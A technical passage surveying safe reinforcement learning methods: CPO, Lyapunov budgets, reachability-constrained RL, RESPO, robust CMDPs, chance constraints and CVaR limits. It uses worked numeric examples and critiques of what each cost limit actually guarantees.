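Achiam and colleagues' constrained policy optimisation (CPO) is designed to keep every policy during training close to the cost limit. It extends *trust region policy optimisation*, which improves a policy in small steps. At each update, the average difference between the old and new action probabilities, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, must stay below a threshold δ.

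The algorithm has to estimate the cost of a new policy before running it. For this it uses the *cost advantage* A_C(s, a), which is the extra future cost of taking action a in state s and then following the old policy, compared with following the old policy from the start. CPO requires

cost of the old policy + (average cost advantage of the new policy's actions)/(1 − γ) ≤ d.

It takes this average over the states the old policy visits, because those are the states in its data. The new policy will visit somewhat different states, so the estimate can be wrong.

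A theorem limits the error. A small change in the action probabilities can change the distribution of visited states only by a limited amount, and each state can contribute only a limited error. The result is

cost of the new policy ≤ d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, of the new policy in any state.

At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400ε. Suppose an unsafe step costs 1 and a safe step costs nothing. The discounted cost of an endless run then cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100. With a limit of 25, the theorem's bound is below 100 only if ε is below about 0.054. Because ε is a maximum over all states, it reaches about 1 if the new policy causes one additional unsafe step, on average, from a single rarely visited state. The bound then exceeds 1,400. The experiments used γ = 0.995, for which the second term is about 5,600ε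 and the highest possible discounted cost is 200.

An algorithm with a loose bound may still perform well, but the evidence for its safety must come from experiments. The practical version also departs from the theorem. It replaces the reward and cost with linear approximations, estimates them from samples, and shortens the step if the estimated constraint fails. When no step can satisfy the constraint, it ignores the reward and reduces the cost as fast as it can. To leave a margin for error, Achiam and colleagues usually increased the cost by a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 time steps.

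"Constrained Policy Optimization" compares its algorithm, CPO, with a Lagrangian method that uses the same trust region. In one task, simulated robots earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay in a strip narrower than the circle. In another, they collected apples and had to avoid bombs. CPO kept the cost approximately within the limit on every task, without losing reward, while the Lagrangian method often overshot the limit or overcorrected.

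On the two simplest tasks, the cost settled almost exactly at the limit. This satisfies the CMDP's constraint, but it also shows that an agent incurs about as much cost as the limit allows. One of these tasks had a limit of 0.1 bombs per episode, so the successful agent still hit roughly one bomb every ten episodes.

### A Lyapunov function for the remaining cost

The method of Chow and colleagues turns the limit on total cost into a separate condition on the agent's choice in each state. It starts from a *baseline policy* that already meets the limit. It then constructs a function L that is never negative, is zero when the episode ends, and is at most d at the start. The agent may use any policy that satisfies, in every state x,

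cost at x + expected value of L at the next state ≤ L(x).

L(x) works like a budget for the rest of the episode, and each step has to pay its cost out of it. Adding the inequality over all the steps shows that the expected total cost is at most L at the start, which is at most d. (Chow and colleagues add up costs without a discount.)

To build L, the method starts with the baseline's expected future cost and adds an allowance for each remaining step, which spreads the unused part of the limit over the episode. For example, suppose the baseline has an expected cost of 5, the limit is 25, and episodes last 1,000 steps on average. Each step receives an allowance of 20/1,000 = 0.02. Suppose also that in some state the baseline's action leads to an average L of 10 at the next state, while a faster action leads to an average of 10.5. The agent may take the faster action with probability p as long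 as 0.5p ≤ 0.02, which means at most 4 per cent of the time.

This function resembles the Lyapunov functions of control theory, but it guarantees only a bound on expected cost, not stability. A classical Lyapunov function falls at every step outside the target state, which proves convergence. L has no target state, and because the cost is zero in a safe state, L only has to avoid rising on average there. An agent that moves among safe states without ever settling therefore satisfies the condition. The theory simply assumes that episodes end. L may also rise on individual runs, and the total cost of a run may exceed d.

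If the model is known and the baseline meets the limit, every later policy in the method's *safe policy iteration* also meets it, and performance never gets worse. The final policy is sure to be optimal only if the baseline is close enough to the optimum, which is hard to check. The versions for unknown models estimate L with neural networks, so approximation errors can break the guarantee.

Chow and colleagues tested the method on a 25-by-25 grid, where a vehicle had to reach a destination in as few moves as possible. It could drive through obstacles, at a cost of 1 each time, and 5 per cent of its moves went in a random direction. In the standard setting, obstacles filled 30 per cent of the grid and the limit on the expected total cost was 5.

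With a known model, safe policy iteration met the limit at every obstacle density and performed well. Lagrangian methods were close to optimal on most grids but began to exceed the limit as obstacles became denser. Two approaches that were more cautious stayed within the limit but hardly improved on the baseline. One of them divides the limit evenly over the longest possible episode. With a limit of 5 and 200 steps, it allows an expected cost of only 0.025 at each step, even where the agent could easily incur less cost on other steps.

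The learning versions started from random policies, so the assumption of a safe baseline did not hold at first. Once they found a policy within the limit, all later policies stayed within it, while Lagrangian methods were more likely to violate it during training. A policy counted as safe if it drove through no more than five obstacles per trip on average, which would be too lax a standard for a real vehicle.

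### Different violations with the same average

Consider two policies in episodes of 1,000 steps, where each unsafe step costs 1 and the limit on the undiscounted total is 25:

- Policy A is unsafe for 25 steps in every episode.
- Policy B is unsafe for all 1,000 steps in one episode out of 40, and never in the other 39.

Policies A and B both have an expected cost of 25 (for B, 1,000/40 = 25), so both meet the limit exactly. An algorithm that compares only expected costs cannot distinguish between them.

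Two policies with the same expected cost can cause very different amounts of harm. If an unsafe step is a collision, policy A collides on every trip and policy B on one trip in 40. If an unsafe step is a motor running slightly too hot, policy A may cause no damage, while policy B destroys the motor because its unsafe steps are concentrated on a few trips. The probability of a violation and the severity of the worst episodes would distinguish the two policies. Averaging over starting conditions can also hide such differences. If one trip in 40 starts on an icy road, policy B might be unsafe whenever there is ice.

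The two-coordinate system from the discussion of stability also meets the limit, because its 18 unsafe steps from (0, 1) have a total cost of only 18. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) object in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that an expected total spreads the danger at one moment over the whole run. A car has to keep a safe distance at all times, because it can collide at a single step even if its average distance is good.

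Discounting weakens the limit further. At γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 counts for 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent, of a violation at the start. In 1,000-step episodes, a policy that is safe for the first 138 steps and unsafe for the remaining 862 has a discounted cost of just under 25. A policy that is unsafe throughout one episode in four has about the same expected discounted cost, but it averages only 250 unsafe steps per episode. Interpreting a cost limit therefore requires knowing whether the sum is discounted.

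### Cost limits in benchmarks

Researchers usually test these algorithms on standard simulated tasks. In 2019 Ray, Achiam and Amodei of OpenAI released Safety Gym, in which robots reach goals or push objects while a separate cost signal records contact with hazards. Ji and colleagues extended it in 2023 as Safety Gymnasium. A cost limit of 25 is now common in these tasks, and Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, cite it as an example of the positive limits used in most earlier work. If each unsafe step costs 1, this limit allows 25 unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode, or 2.5 per cent.

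Wagner and colleagues argue that a limit on the expected cost of violations has no meaning when a violation is a catastrophe, because no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable. They also object that a positive limit confuses the requirement with a setting of the algorithm, and that the designer ends up adjusting it until the results look good. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) likewise notes that choosing the limit often takes much tuning and prior knowledge of the task.

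Wagner and colleagues trained existing algorithms with limits of 0 and 15 to see what a positive limit does. On the easier tasks, the higher limit made the agents significantly less safe without substantially increasing reward. On the harder tasks, it increased reward modestly but again made the agents clearly less safe.

The objection is convincing against a limit of 25 collisions, but not against every positive limit. If disturbances are unbounded, every policy may have some chance of failure, in which case a limit of zero rules out all policies. The designer then has to accept a positive limit, such as one expected failure in ten million trips. This limit can be a meaningful requirement if it comes from a judgement about the harm rather than from a benchmark's settings.

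### Setting the limit to zero

Since costs are never negative, an expected total of zero means that the probability of any violation is zero. A cost limit of zero therefore comes close to robust constraint satisfaction. Suppose the wind on the example road is random, with every value between −0.2 and 0.2 equally likely. A vehicle that starts beyond 4 has a small but positive chance of meeting a run of strong winds long enough to push it off the road. Over an unlimited time, the expected cost can be zero only for starts between −4 and 4, which form the robustly safe set.

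Such a policy is hard to learn from samples. Even after 1,000 episodes without a violation, a violation rate of up to 0.3 per cent is still consistent with the data at the 95 per cent confidence level. In the usual algorithms, a zero limit also means that the Lagrange multiplier can never fall, because the measured cost is never below the limit. The result depends heavily on the multiplier's starting value, and the agent may become too cautious to achieve anything.

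CPO has a different problem. In a small example from Wagner and colleagues, a doorway leads to a room where one action earns a reward and another causes damage. An untrained agent sometimes picks the damaging action, so going through the doorway raises its expected cost. CPO's updates only lower this cost and never make the agent more likely to enter the room, even though it could have learned to behave safely inside and earn the reward.

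SB-TRPO first calculates the largest reduction in cost that a small update could achieve. It then requires only a fraction of that reduction, 75 per cent in the main experiments, and uses the remaining freedom to increase the reward. In problems with finitely many states and actions, exact updates of this kind provably converge to the lowest achievable cost and to the best reward among the policies with that cost. The practical algorithm uses approximations, for which the proofs cover only local improvements under certain conditions.

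SB-TRPO was compared with ten other algorithms on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, all with a cost limit of zero and five seeds each. The table covers SB-TRPO, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to PPO. Each cell gives the average return, counting episodes with a violation as zero, followed by the share of episodes without violations.

| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
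| Car, circle | 7.5 / 99% | 0.96 / 99% | 7.5 / 86% |
| Point robot, push | 0.33 / 79% | −1.2 / 77% | −0.29 / 59% |
| Car, push | 0.38 / 71% | −1.3 / 93% | −0.13 / 65% |
| Point robot, goal | 1.6 / 68% | −1.3 / 86% | 1.3 / 47% |
| Car, goal | 1.4 / 66% | −0.73 / 82% | 1.2 / 45% |
| Hopper, speed limit | 860 / 100% | 880 / 100% | 510 / 58% |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 48 / 98% | −3.8 / 99% | 18 / 57% |

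SB-TRPO had a positive return on every task. CPO was safer on several of them but had a negative return on five of the seven, which fits the doorway example. None of the algorithms came close to zero violations on the harder tasks. Wagner and colleagues suspect that rare cost signals and noisy estimates partly explain this, and they recommend additional safeguards in deployment. They don't count violations during training because they assume that training takes place in simulation.

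An average cost within the limit can be misleading, because some episodes may far exceed it. On the task where a car drives to a goal, SB-TRPO's average cost was 18, which would satisfy a limit of 25. But about a third of the episodes contained a violation, so the average cost of those episodes must have been above 50.

### Constraints on the worst moment

Another reply is to replace the sum of costs by the worst moment of the run. The method of Yu and colleagues, *reachability constrained reinforcement learning* (RCRL), describes the constraint by a function h that is positive when the agent violates it. On the road, h = |x| − 5. The *safety value* V_h(s) of a policy is the largest h that occurs at any time after the agent starts from s. It satisfies

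V_h(s) = the larger of h(s) and V_h(next state).

If V_h(s) is zero or less, the policy never breaks the constraint when it starts from s. The two-coordinate system peaks at 7.75 when it starts from (0, 1), so its safety value there is 2.75, which is above zero.

This is the idea behind Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, with two changes. The algorithm learns the safety value from experience, without a grid or a model, and it maximises reward among the policies that satisfy the constraint. A neural network supplies a separate Lagrange multiplier for each starting state. When a violation is unavoidable from a starting state, the multiplier grows until it reaches a cap, and the agent concentrates on keeping the worst violation small.

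Yu and colleagues first tested RCRL on a simple system with two state variables, for which they could compute the largest safe set numerically. The learned set matched it closely. They then had a simulated quadrotor follow a circle that extended beyond its permitted range of altitudes. RCRL learned to follow the circle inside the range without violations. A method based on barrier functions was also safe, but so conservative that the aircraft only moved horizontally. A Lagrangian method that limited expected cost earned more reward but violated the constraint. On three Safety Gym tasks, RCRL satisfied the constraints best, with comparable or better returns.

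The theory behind RCRL assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, so it does not cover random disturbances such as wind. It also applies only to the policy after convergence. RCRL had more violations early in training because it explores the boundary of the safe set.

The learning rule contains a further approximation. To ensure convergence, it calculates the safety value as

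(1 − γ)h(s) + γ × the larger of h(s) and V_h(next state).

Suppose γ = 0.99, h(s) = −2 and the next state has a value of 0.01, meaning a slight violation follows. The formula gives −0.02 + 0.0099 = −0.0101, so the state counts as safe. A discount factor closer to 1 reduces this error.

Ganai and colleagues extend the approach to stochastic systems. Their method, RESPO, estimates the probability φ(s) that even the safest policy will violate the constraint at some time after state s. Where φ is zero, the agent maximises reward subject to an expected future cost of zero. Where φ is one, it minimises the future cost. In between, it weights the first aim by 1 − φ and the second by φ.

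RCRL minimises only the worst violation, so an agent isn't penalised for smaller ones and may remain outside the safe set indefinitely. The second aim, minimising the total cost of violations, corrects this by penalising the smaller ones too. Ganai and colleagues prove that, in deterministic systems, the best policy then returns to the safe set whenever possible, if the discount factor is close enough to 1.

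In the RESPO paper's experiments, RESPO achieved the best balance of reward and cost on simulated robots from three benchmark suites. On a running robot with a speed limit, it earned the highest reward among the safe learning methods and had no violations. On a task where a robot had to press buttons among moving obstacles, RCRL earned slightly more reward than RESPO but had over three times as many violations. PPO-Lagrangian with a cost limit of zero had few violations but earned almost no reward.

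RESPO does not restore the strict standard in noisy systems. If the safest policy has a 10 per cent chance of a violation, the method still gives reward a weight of 0.9. The estimate of φ also discounts future violations, so at γ = 0.99 a violation that is certain to occur 500 steps ahead is given a probability of only about 0.7 per cent.

### Cost limits under an uncertain model

All the limits so far apply to a policy's runs under one set of transition probabilities. If the real system differs from the simulator, the expected cost differs too. For example, if policy B is unsafe in one out of 40 simulated episodes but one out of 20 real episodes, its true expected cost is 50, twice the limit.

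A *robust CMDP* addresses this by requiring that the expected cost stay within the limit for every model in a stated set:

J_C(π) ≤ d for every transition model P in the set 𝒫.

If the set includes the model with one bad episode in 20, policy B fails. Policy A still passes if it is unsafe for exactly 25 steps under every model. The requirement protects against errors in the probabilities, but it still limits only the average cost.

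With a limit of zero, a robust CMDP can express robust constraint satisfaction exactly. For each allowed sequence of disturbances, the designer includes one model in which that sequence is certain to occur. If the expected cost is zero under all of these models, no allowed sequence causes a violation.

The extra protection makes the problem harder to solve because the model that is worst for the reward may not be the one that is worst for the cost. An algorithm then cannot simplify the Lagrangian approach by combining reward and cost into one penalised reward and looking for a single worst model.

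### Where an expected limit fits

A limit on expected cost is the right requirement when harm adds up over many episodes and no single episode can do irreparable damage. Suppose each unsafe step adds one unit of wear to a machine, and the operator can tolerate 25,000 units over 1,000 episodes. Policy A produces exactly 25,000 units, while Policy B produces 25,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 4,900 because the number of bad episodes varies. This difference matters little if the operator can replace parts as they wear out and long unsafe periods do no additional damage. The sum should not be discounted, since wear at step 500 costs as much to repair as wear at the start. Chow and colleagues mention a similar case in system maintenance, where a system can tolerate a certain expected number of visits to an undesirable region.

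A limit on expected cost suits energy use for the same reason if the concern is a fleet's total electricity bill. Wagner and colleagues also treat a single robot's need to finish its mission before its battery runs out as a soft constraint, but a robot whose average consumption equals the battery's capacity could run out of power on half of its missions. If being stranded is a serious failure, the remaining charge should be part of the state, with the constraint that it never reaches zero. Yu and colleagues show how to express a budget in this way.

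One system may need both hard and soft constraints. Ganai and colleagues simulated two drones that had to fly through a narrow tunnel one after the other. The hard constraints were to avoid the walls and to stay at least 0.5 metres apart, with wall avoidance taking priority. The soft constraint was to stay within 0.8 metres of each other so that the drones could communicate. With RESPO, the drones never touched the walls and almost always kept the minimum distance. They exceeded the communication range in the middle of the flight, when one had to wait for the other to pass.

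## Limits on the probability and severity of violations

A limit on expected cost does not distinguish frequent small violations from rare disasters with the same average cost. Designers who care about the difference can limit the probability of a violation or the cost of the worst episodes.

### Risk per step and risk per episode

A *stepwise chance constraint* limits the probability of a violation at each single time step:

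P(the state is outside the constraint set at step k) ≤ δ, for every step k.

A *joint chance constraint* limits the probability of any violation during a whole episode:

P(the state is outside the constraint set at one or more steps) ≤ δ.

The gap between the risk of a violation at each step and the risk over a whole episode widens as the episode gets longer. If the risk is 0.1 per cent at each step, independently of the other steps, the probability of at least one violation is about 9.5 per cent over 100 steps, 63 per cent over 1,000 steps (1 − 0.999^1000) and more than 99 per cent over 5,000 steps. It approaches 100 per cent as the number of steps grows without limit.

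Limiting the probability of a violation at each step does not determine the probability of at least one violation in an episode, because violations are rarely independent. A vehicle that is off the road at one step, for example, is usually still off it at the next. Suppose each episode has 1,000 steps. If one episode in 1,000 is unsafe throughout and the others are safe, the risk is 0.1 per cent both per step and per episode. If every episode has exactly one unsafe step, at a random time, the risk per step is the same, but the risk per episode is 100 per cent.

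The *union bound* gives a limit that holds for any pattern of dependence. Let N be the number of unsafe steps in an episode. In an episode with a violation N is at least 1, and in an episode without one it is 0. The probability of a violation can therefore never exceed the average of N, which is the sum of the risks at the individual steps:

P(any violation) ≤ E[N] = P(violation at step 1) + P(violation at step 2) + …

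Keeping the expected number of unsafe steps at or below δ is enough to satisfy a joint chance constraint. To keep the total risk over 1,000 steps within 1 per cent, for example, the designer can limit the risk at each step to 0.001 per cent. The expected number of unsafe steps is an ordinary undiscounted cost, so any CMDP algorithm can work with it. According to Wachi and colleagues, few methods handle joint chance constraints directly. Ono and colleagues used the union bound in 2015 to plan for robots in space exploration, and others assume linear, known dynamics.

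Adding up the risks at each step gives a bound close to the true joint risk if violations are rare and independent. For example, a risk of 0.001 per cent at each of 1,000 steps gives a joint risk of 0.995 per cent, compared with a bound of 1 per cent. The bound becomes very cautious when unsafe steps come in long runs.

### Frequency and severity

The average cost of the worst episodes is the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). For a fraction ε, it is

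CVaR_ε = (1/ε) × the integral of q(τ) from τ = 1 − ε to 1,

where q(τ) is the cost that a share τ of episodes does not exceed. With ε = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average. A CVaR constraint requires it to stay at or below a limit d.

The table applies these measures to policy A, which is unsafe for 25 of the 1,000 steps in every episode, and policy B, which is unsafe for all 1,000 steps in one episode in 40. Each unsafe step has a cost of 1, and A's unsafe steps are equally likely to fall anywhere in the episode.

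| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 25 | 25 |
| Risk at each step | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Risk of any violation in an episode | 100% | 2.5% |
| Average cost of the worst 5% of episodes | 25 | 500 |
| Highest possible cost | 25 | 1,000 |

Half of the worst 5 per cent of B's episodes have a cost of 1,000 and the other half have a cost of zero, so the average cost is 500. Only B satisfies a joint chance constraint of 5 per cent, while only A satisfies a CVaR limit of 25 at the same 5 per cent level. Neither constraint is therefore stricter than the other, and a stepwise limit does not distinguish between the two policies.

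An *almost-sure* constraint must hold with probability one. It may require that no step is ever unsafe, or only that the total cost never exceeds d. With d = 25, policy A satisfies the second version but violates the first in every episode, so a claim of "almost sure" safety is ambiguous unless it specifies whether it covers each step or the total cost.

Some of the constraints do have an order, when the costs are never negative:

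- Safety with probability one satisfies every joint chance constraint. For that requirement, the difference between steps and episodes disappears, since a sum of zero risks is zero.
- A joint chance constraint at δ implies a stepwise one at the same δ.
- An expected number of unsafe steps of at most δ implies a joint chance constraint at δ.
- If the total cost is at most d with probability one, then CVaR is at most d for every ε, and if CVaR is at most d, so is the expected cost.

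Conversely, a limit of d on the expected cost implies only that CVaR is at most d/ε. Policy B reaches this maximum, since 25/0.05 = 500.

A CVaR constraint can also limit the probability of a violation, but only if d is below the cost of a single unsafe step. Suppose that cost is 1, d = 0.2 and ε = 0.05. If more than 5 per cent of episodes contained a violation, the worst 5 per cent would cost at least 1 on average, which is above d. If a smaller share p contains one, the average is at least p/0.05, so p can be at most 1 per cent. The limit of 25 that is common in benchmarks does not limit the probability of a violation.

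### Converting one constraint into another

Wachi and colleagues try to bring this variety into order by proving that some formulations can express others. Their main tool is a running budget. The agent starts with a budget η₀ = d and updates it after each step:

η_{k+1} = (η_k − c_k)/γ,

where c_k is the cost of the step and the division by γ adjusts for discounting. The total discounted cost stays within d exactly when c_k ≤ η_k at every step. Costs are never negative, so a budget that has fallen below zero cannot recover.

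This turns one limit on a total into a separate limit for each step. Wachi and colleagues conclude that two formulations are general enough to contain several of the others. Both have a threshold that may change from step to step. One applies it to the expected cost of each step, and the other requires the cost of every step to stay within it with probability one.

By their definition, one formulation contains another if, for each constraint of the second kind, some constraint of the first kind allows exactly the same policies. The budget argument does not establish this for thresholds that the designer fixes in advance. Suppose a trip has two steps, and at each step the driver can go fast at a cost of 1 or slowly at no cost. An undiscounted limit of 1 on the total cost allows the driver to go fast at either step but not at both. No fixed pair of per-step thresholds reproduces this limit,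 because allowing the driver to go fast at either step requires a threshold of at least 1 at each, which also allows going fast twice, for a total of 2.

The proofs avoid this problem by letting the thresholds vary. In the almost-sure case, the threshold is the remaining budget, which depends on what has happened so far in the run. In the expected-cost case, it is the average remaining budget under a given policy, so each policy has its own thresholds. The equations are correct for any given policy, but they don't give an algorithm one fixed set of limits to enforce while it searches for a policy.

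For almost-sure limits, adding the remaining budget to the state solves the problem. A driver who has already gone fast is then in a different state from one who has not, and the constraint is that the budget never becomes negative. Sauté RL (Sootla et al., 2022) takes this approach. Wachi and colleagues list it among the methods whose safety guarantee applies after convergence but not during training. This does not help with expected cost, because the average budget over all the other runs cannot be determined from a single run.

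Wachi and colleagues' result on joint chance constraints needs no moving thresholds. If the designer limits the risk at each of n steps to δ/n, the union bound guarantees a joint risk of at most δ. They call such a constraint a *conservative approximation*, which means only that every policy that satisfies it also satisfies the original constraint. It may still exclude almost all policies. For example, Policy B satisfies a joint limit of 2.5 per cent, but the per-step limits exclude it because its expected number of unsafe steps is 25, which is 1,000 times the 0.025 they allow.

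### Learning with a joint chance constraint

In *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) examine how much reward is lost when a joint chance constraint is replaced by its more cautious union-bound substitute. They compare the best policy under each. They write the substitute as a lower limit on the average share of safe steps. For 1,000 steps and δ = 5 per cent, that limit is 99.995 per cent.

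Let R be the highest return under the joint constraint and R' the highest return under the substitute. If the class of policies is rich enough to represent any behaviour, then

R' ≤ R ≤ R' + λδ(n − 1)/n,

where n is the number of steps and λ is the best Lagrange multiplier for the substitute. The left inequality follows from the union bound. To prove the right one, Chen and colleagues loosen the required share of safe steps to 1 − δ. Every policy that satisfies the joint constraint also satisfies this looser one, and λ limits how much return the loosening can add.

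For example, with λ = 100 and δ = 0.05, the substitute loses at most about 5 units of return. The gap is zero at δ = 0, where both constraints rule out all violations. It may not shrink steadily as δ decreases to 0, because λ depends on δ and is large where the constraint is hard to satisfy.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the joint constraint offers a better trade-off between reward and safety. That holds if the probability of a violation is all that matters. But a joint constraint does not penalise further violations in the same episode, so the extra return can come from policies like B, which stay outside the constraint set for a long time once they leave it. If the episode ends at the first violation, as it would in a crash, the number of unsafe steps is at most 1, so its average equals the probability of a violation and the two constraints are the same.

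To train a policy on the joint constraint, an algorithm needs to know how the probability of a safe episode changes with the policy's parameters θ. Chen and colleagues derive this gradient:

gradient of P(safe episode) = E[G × the sum over steps of ∇_θ log π(a_k|s_k)],

where G is 1 if every step of the episode was safe and 0 otherwise. An episode with a single unsafe step contributes nothing to the estimate, even if the agent behaved well until then. If only 2 per cent of episodes are safe at the start of training, the other 98 per cent provide no information about safety.

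With a second version of the formula, the agent learns more from these episodes. This version replaces G with the probability of remaining safe from the current step onwards, which a critic has to estimate, and it uses every step up to the first violation. Chen and colleagues expect it to give less noisy estimates, but they present this result as an intuition because their proof leaves out the log π term.

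The algorithm adjusts a multiplier on the safety probability. If δ is the permitted fraction of episodes with a violation, the multiplier rises in proportion to 1 − δ after each such episode and falls in proportion to δ after each safe one. With δ = 5 per cent, one episode with a violation raises the multiplier as much as 19 safe episodes lower it. The multiplier is steady on average when violations occur at the permitted rate, so the agent tends to use its whole allowance, just as an agent with a cost limit tends to incur the permitted cost.

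Under this scheme, the average safety probability of all the policies produced over a long enough training run is at least 1 − δ, but individual policies may fall short. The proof assumes that the algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy for each value of the multiplier, while the practical version takes a single gradient step. In the experiments, an agent trained for 250,000 episodes to steer around five obstacles to a goal, with a target safety of 95 per cent.

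### The states that meet a probability limit

A probability limit also changes which starting states count as safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications* (Huh and Yang, 2020) defines the *maximal probabilistic safe set* for a tolerance α as the set of all states from which the lowest achievable probability of a violation is at most α.

This set can be much larger than the robustly safe set. In the road example, the next state is 1.2x + u + w and the edges are at −5 and 5. Suppose a gust of w = 0.2 blows with probability 0.1 at each step, independently of the other steps, and w = 0 otherwise. A vehicle starts at x = 4.5 and steers as hard as it can towards the middle, with u = −1. Its distance from the right-hand edge, y = 5 − x, starts at 0.5. A calm step changes y to 1.2y, and a gust changes it to 1.2y − 0.2.

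Four calm steps take y from 0.5 to 1.04, inside the robustly safe set, where no allowed wind can endanger the vehicle. Four gusts take it to 0.4, 0.28, 0.136 and then −0.037, which is off the road. The probability of four gusts in a row is 1 in 10,000. Other sequences also take it off the road, such as three gusts, a calm step and another gust. The total probability that the vehicle ever leaves the road is about 6 in 10,000.

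A joint limit of 1 per cent therefore allows a start at 4.5, even for a journey that never ends. The highest start it allows is about 4.63, compared with about 4.83 under a limit of 20 per cent and 4 under the robust standard.

Even a guarantee with probability one can fall short of the robust standard. The gusts in this example only push to the right, so a vehicle at −4.9 can return to the middle with certainty. But if the allowed disturbances range from −0.2 to 0.2, a single gust to the left carries it to −5.08. Brunke and colleagues describe a chance constraint with p = 1 as identical to a hard constraint. This is accurate for disturbances that the assumed distribution can produce, but not for every disturbance in a larger set.

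Safety with probability one and safety under every allowed disturbance sequence are equivalent in many models with independent disturbances. This holds if the dynamics and the policy are continuous, the constraint set includes its boundary, and every small region of the set of allowed disturbances has positive probability. Under these conditions, if one sequence causes a violation, slightly different sequences do too, and together they have positive probability. A policy that is safe with probability one therefore cannot violate the constraints under any allowed sequence.

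Huh and Yang learn the probabilistic safe set without a model by adding one variable to the state. The variable starts at 1 and becomes 0 after the first unsafe state. An unsafe state incurs a cost of 1 only while the variable is 1, so a run's total cost is 1 if it contains a violation and 0 otherwise. The expected total cost is therefore exactly the probability of a violation, which the union bound can overestimate.

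Methods for expected cost therefore apply. Huh and Yang use the Lyapunov budget of Chow and colleagues, with α as the limit for every state that the current policy keeps safe. With exact calculations, these states stay safe under the next policy, so the set of safe states never shrinks. The budget's allowance for each step is the smallest value over all the safe states, so it is zero if any of them is exactly at the limit α.

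Safe policies avoid the edge of the safe set, where their estimates are least reliable. Huh and Yang therefore add an exploratory policy that takes as much risk as the Lyapunov condition permits. They tested the method with α = 0.2, a tolerance of one unsafe episode in five. After 100 million steps on a simple system with a position and a velocity, the agents with the exploratory policy identified 44 per cent of the true safe set on average, compared with 34 per cent for ordinary Q-learning.

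On a simulated robot arm, unsafe states misclassified as safe made up 4.1 per cent of all states with the exploratory policy, 5.2 per cent with the Lyapunov condition alone and 7.3 per cent with the baseline. Huh and Yang acknowledge that the theoretical guarantees do not strictly hold in practice because the agent uses approximate probabilities.

Two of the algorithm's approximations make states look safer than they are. On the robot arm, it uses the lower of two critics' estimates of the danger to avoid overestimating it. It also discounts the future, which amounts to assuming the episode may end at any step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a constant risk of 0.1 per cent per step, the estimated probability of a violation is about 9 per cent, while the undiscounted probability over 1,000 steps is 63 per cent.

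### Limiting the cost of the worst episodes

For a CVaR constraint, the algorithm has to learn the distribution of costs, not just their average. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) trains a critic to estimate quantiles of the future cost, where each quantile is the cost that a given share of outcomes stays below. The method estimates CVaR by averaging the upper quantiles. The policy maximises reward minus a Lagrange multiplier times this estimate.

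The multiplier depends on measured costs and rises when the average cost of the worst episodes in a recent window exceeds the limit. An earlier method, WCSAC, also used the critic's estimate to set the multiplier, so a critic that underestimated the tail early in training kept the penalty too low.

Keswani and colleagues compared the algorithm with five other algorithms on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25. Its average cost was below the limit on every task and the lowest on seven, including a tie at zero. On a simulated driving task, none of the algorithms met the limit of 0.1 collisions or departures from the road per episode, which the researchers attribute to unavoidable randomness in the traffic.

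The Safety-Gymnasium results are weak evidence about rare disasters. The experiments set ε to 0.5, so the constraint covered the worse half of episodes. At this setting, a policy that is unsafe for all 1,000 steps in one episode out of 100 has an average cost of 10 and a CVaR of 20, and would satisfy the constraint. The same policy has a CVaR of 200 at ε = 0.05.

The paper also reports average costs, not the costs of the worst episodes. Part of the improvement over the algorithms that limit expected cost comes from the constraint itself, because holding the worse half to 25 is stricter than holding the average to 25. On the task where a one-legged robot must obey a speed limit, the average cost was 12.5 with a reported spread of 23.4. Costs can't be negative, so a spread that large means some of the costs behind the average were above 25.

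A CVaR constraint also allows a share of episodes to exceed its limit. That share must be smaller than ε, since otherwise the worst fraction would cost more than d on average. At ε = 0.5, almost half of the episodes could cost slightly more than 25. Keswani and colleagues prove a tighter bound under an assumption about the shape of the tail. If costs beyond the threshold of the worst fraction follow an exponential distribution, at most 37 per cent of that fraction can exceed the limit, which is 18 per cent of all episodes at ε = 0.5. (The theorem uses ε for the share of episodes outside the tail, while the rest of the paper uses it for the tail. At 0.5 both readings agree.)

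### Errors in the tail

The rarer the events a constraint covers, the harder they are to estimate. Keswani and colleagues prove that if the critic's quantiles have a root-mean-square error of e, its estimate of CVaR is off by at most e/√ε. With e = 5, this bound is about 7 when ε = 0.5, 22 when ε = 0.05, and 158 when ε = 0.001.

They show how a designer could allow for this by lowering the limit by e/√ε, but do not do this in their experiments. The true distribution is unknown, so nobody can calculate the error e. They argue that the error is small because the critic's training loss quickly becomes small. However, the loss compares the critic's predictions with targets that come partly from its own estimates. A low loss therefore shows that the estimates are consistent with one another and with the recorded data, but it reveals little about events that the data do not contain.

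Measured costs have the same weakness. The researchers evaluated each trained agent over 30 episodes. An agent that behaved like policy B would have a 47 per cent chance of completing all 30 without a violation, and its measured CVaR would then be zero.

Accurate estimates can also become wrong when conditions change after training. In the road example, a vehicle that starts at 4.5 has a failure probability of about 6 in 10,000 if gusts blow 10 per cent of the time. If gusts become twice as frequent, the probability rises about 25-fold, to roughly 1.5 per cent, and starting at 4.5 no longer meets a limit of 1 per cent. The increase is so large because a failure takes at least four gusts, each of which is now twice as likely.

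The failure probability can change even if the frequency of gusts stays the same. Suppose gusts still blow 10 per cent of the time, but now one trip in ten is windy from start to finish and the others are calm. Every windy trip from 4.5 ends off the road, so the failure probability is 10 per cent. An engineer who checks only how often the wind blows would see no difference from the training conditions.

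Starting at x = 4 is safe in all of these cases because the robust calculation uses only the wind's maximum strength. The calculation fails if the wind becomes stronger than 0.2, while a probability limit can fail if the wind's strength, frequency or timing changes.

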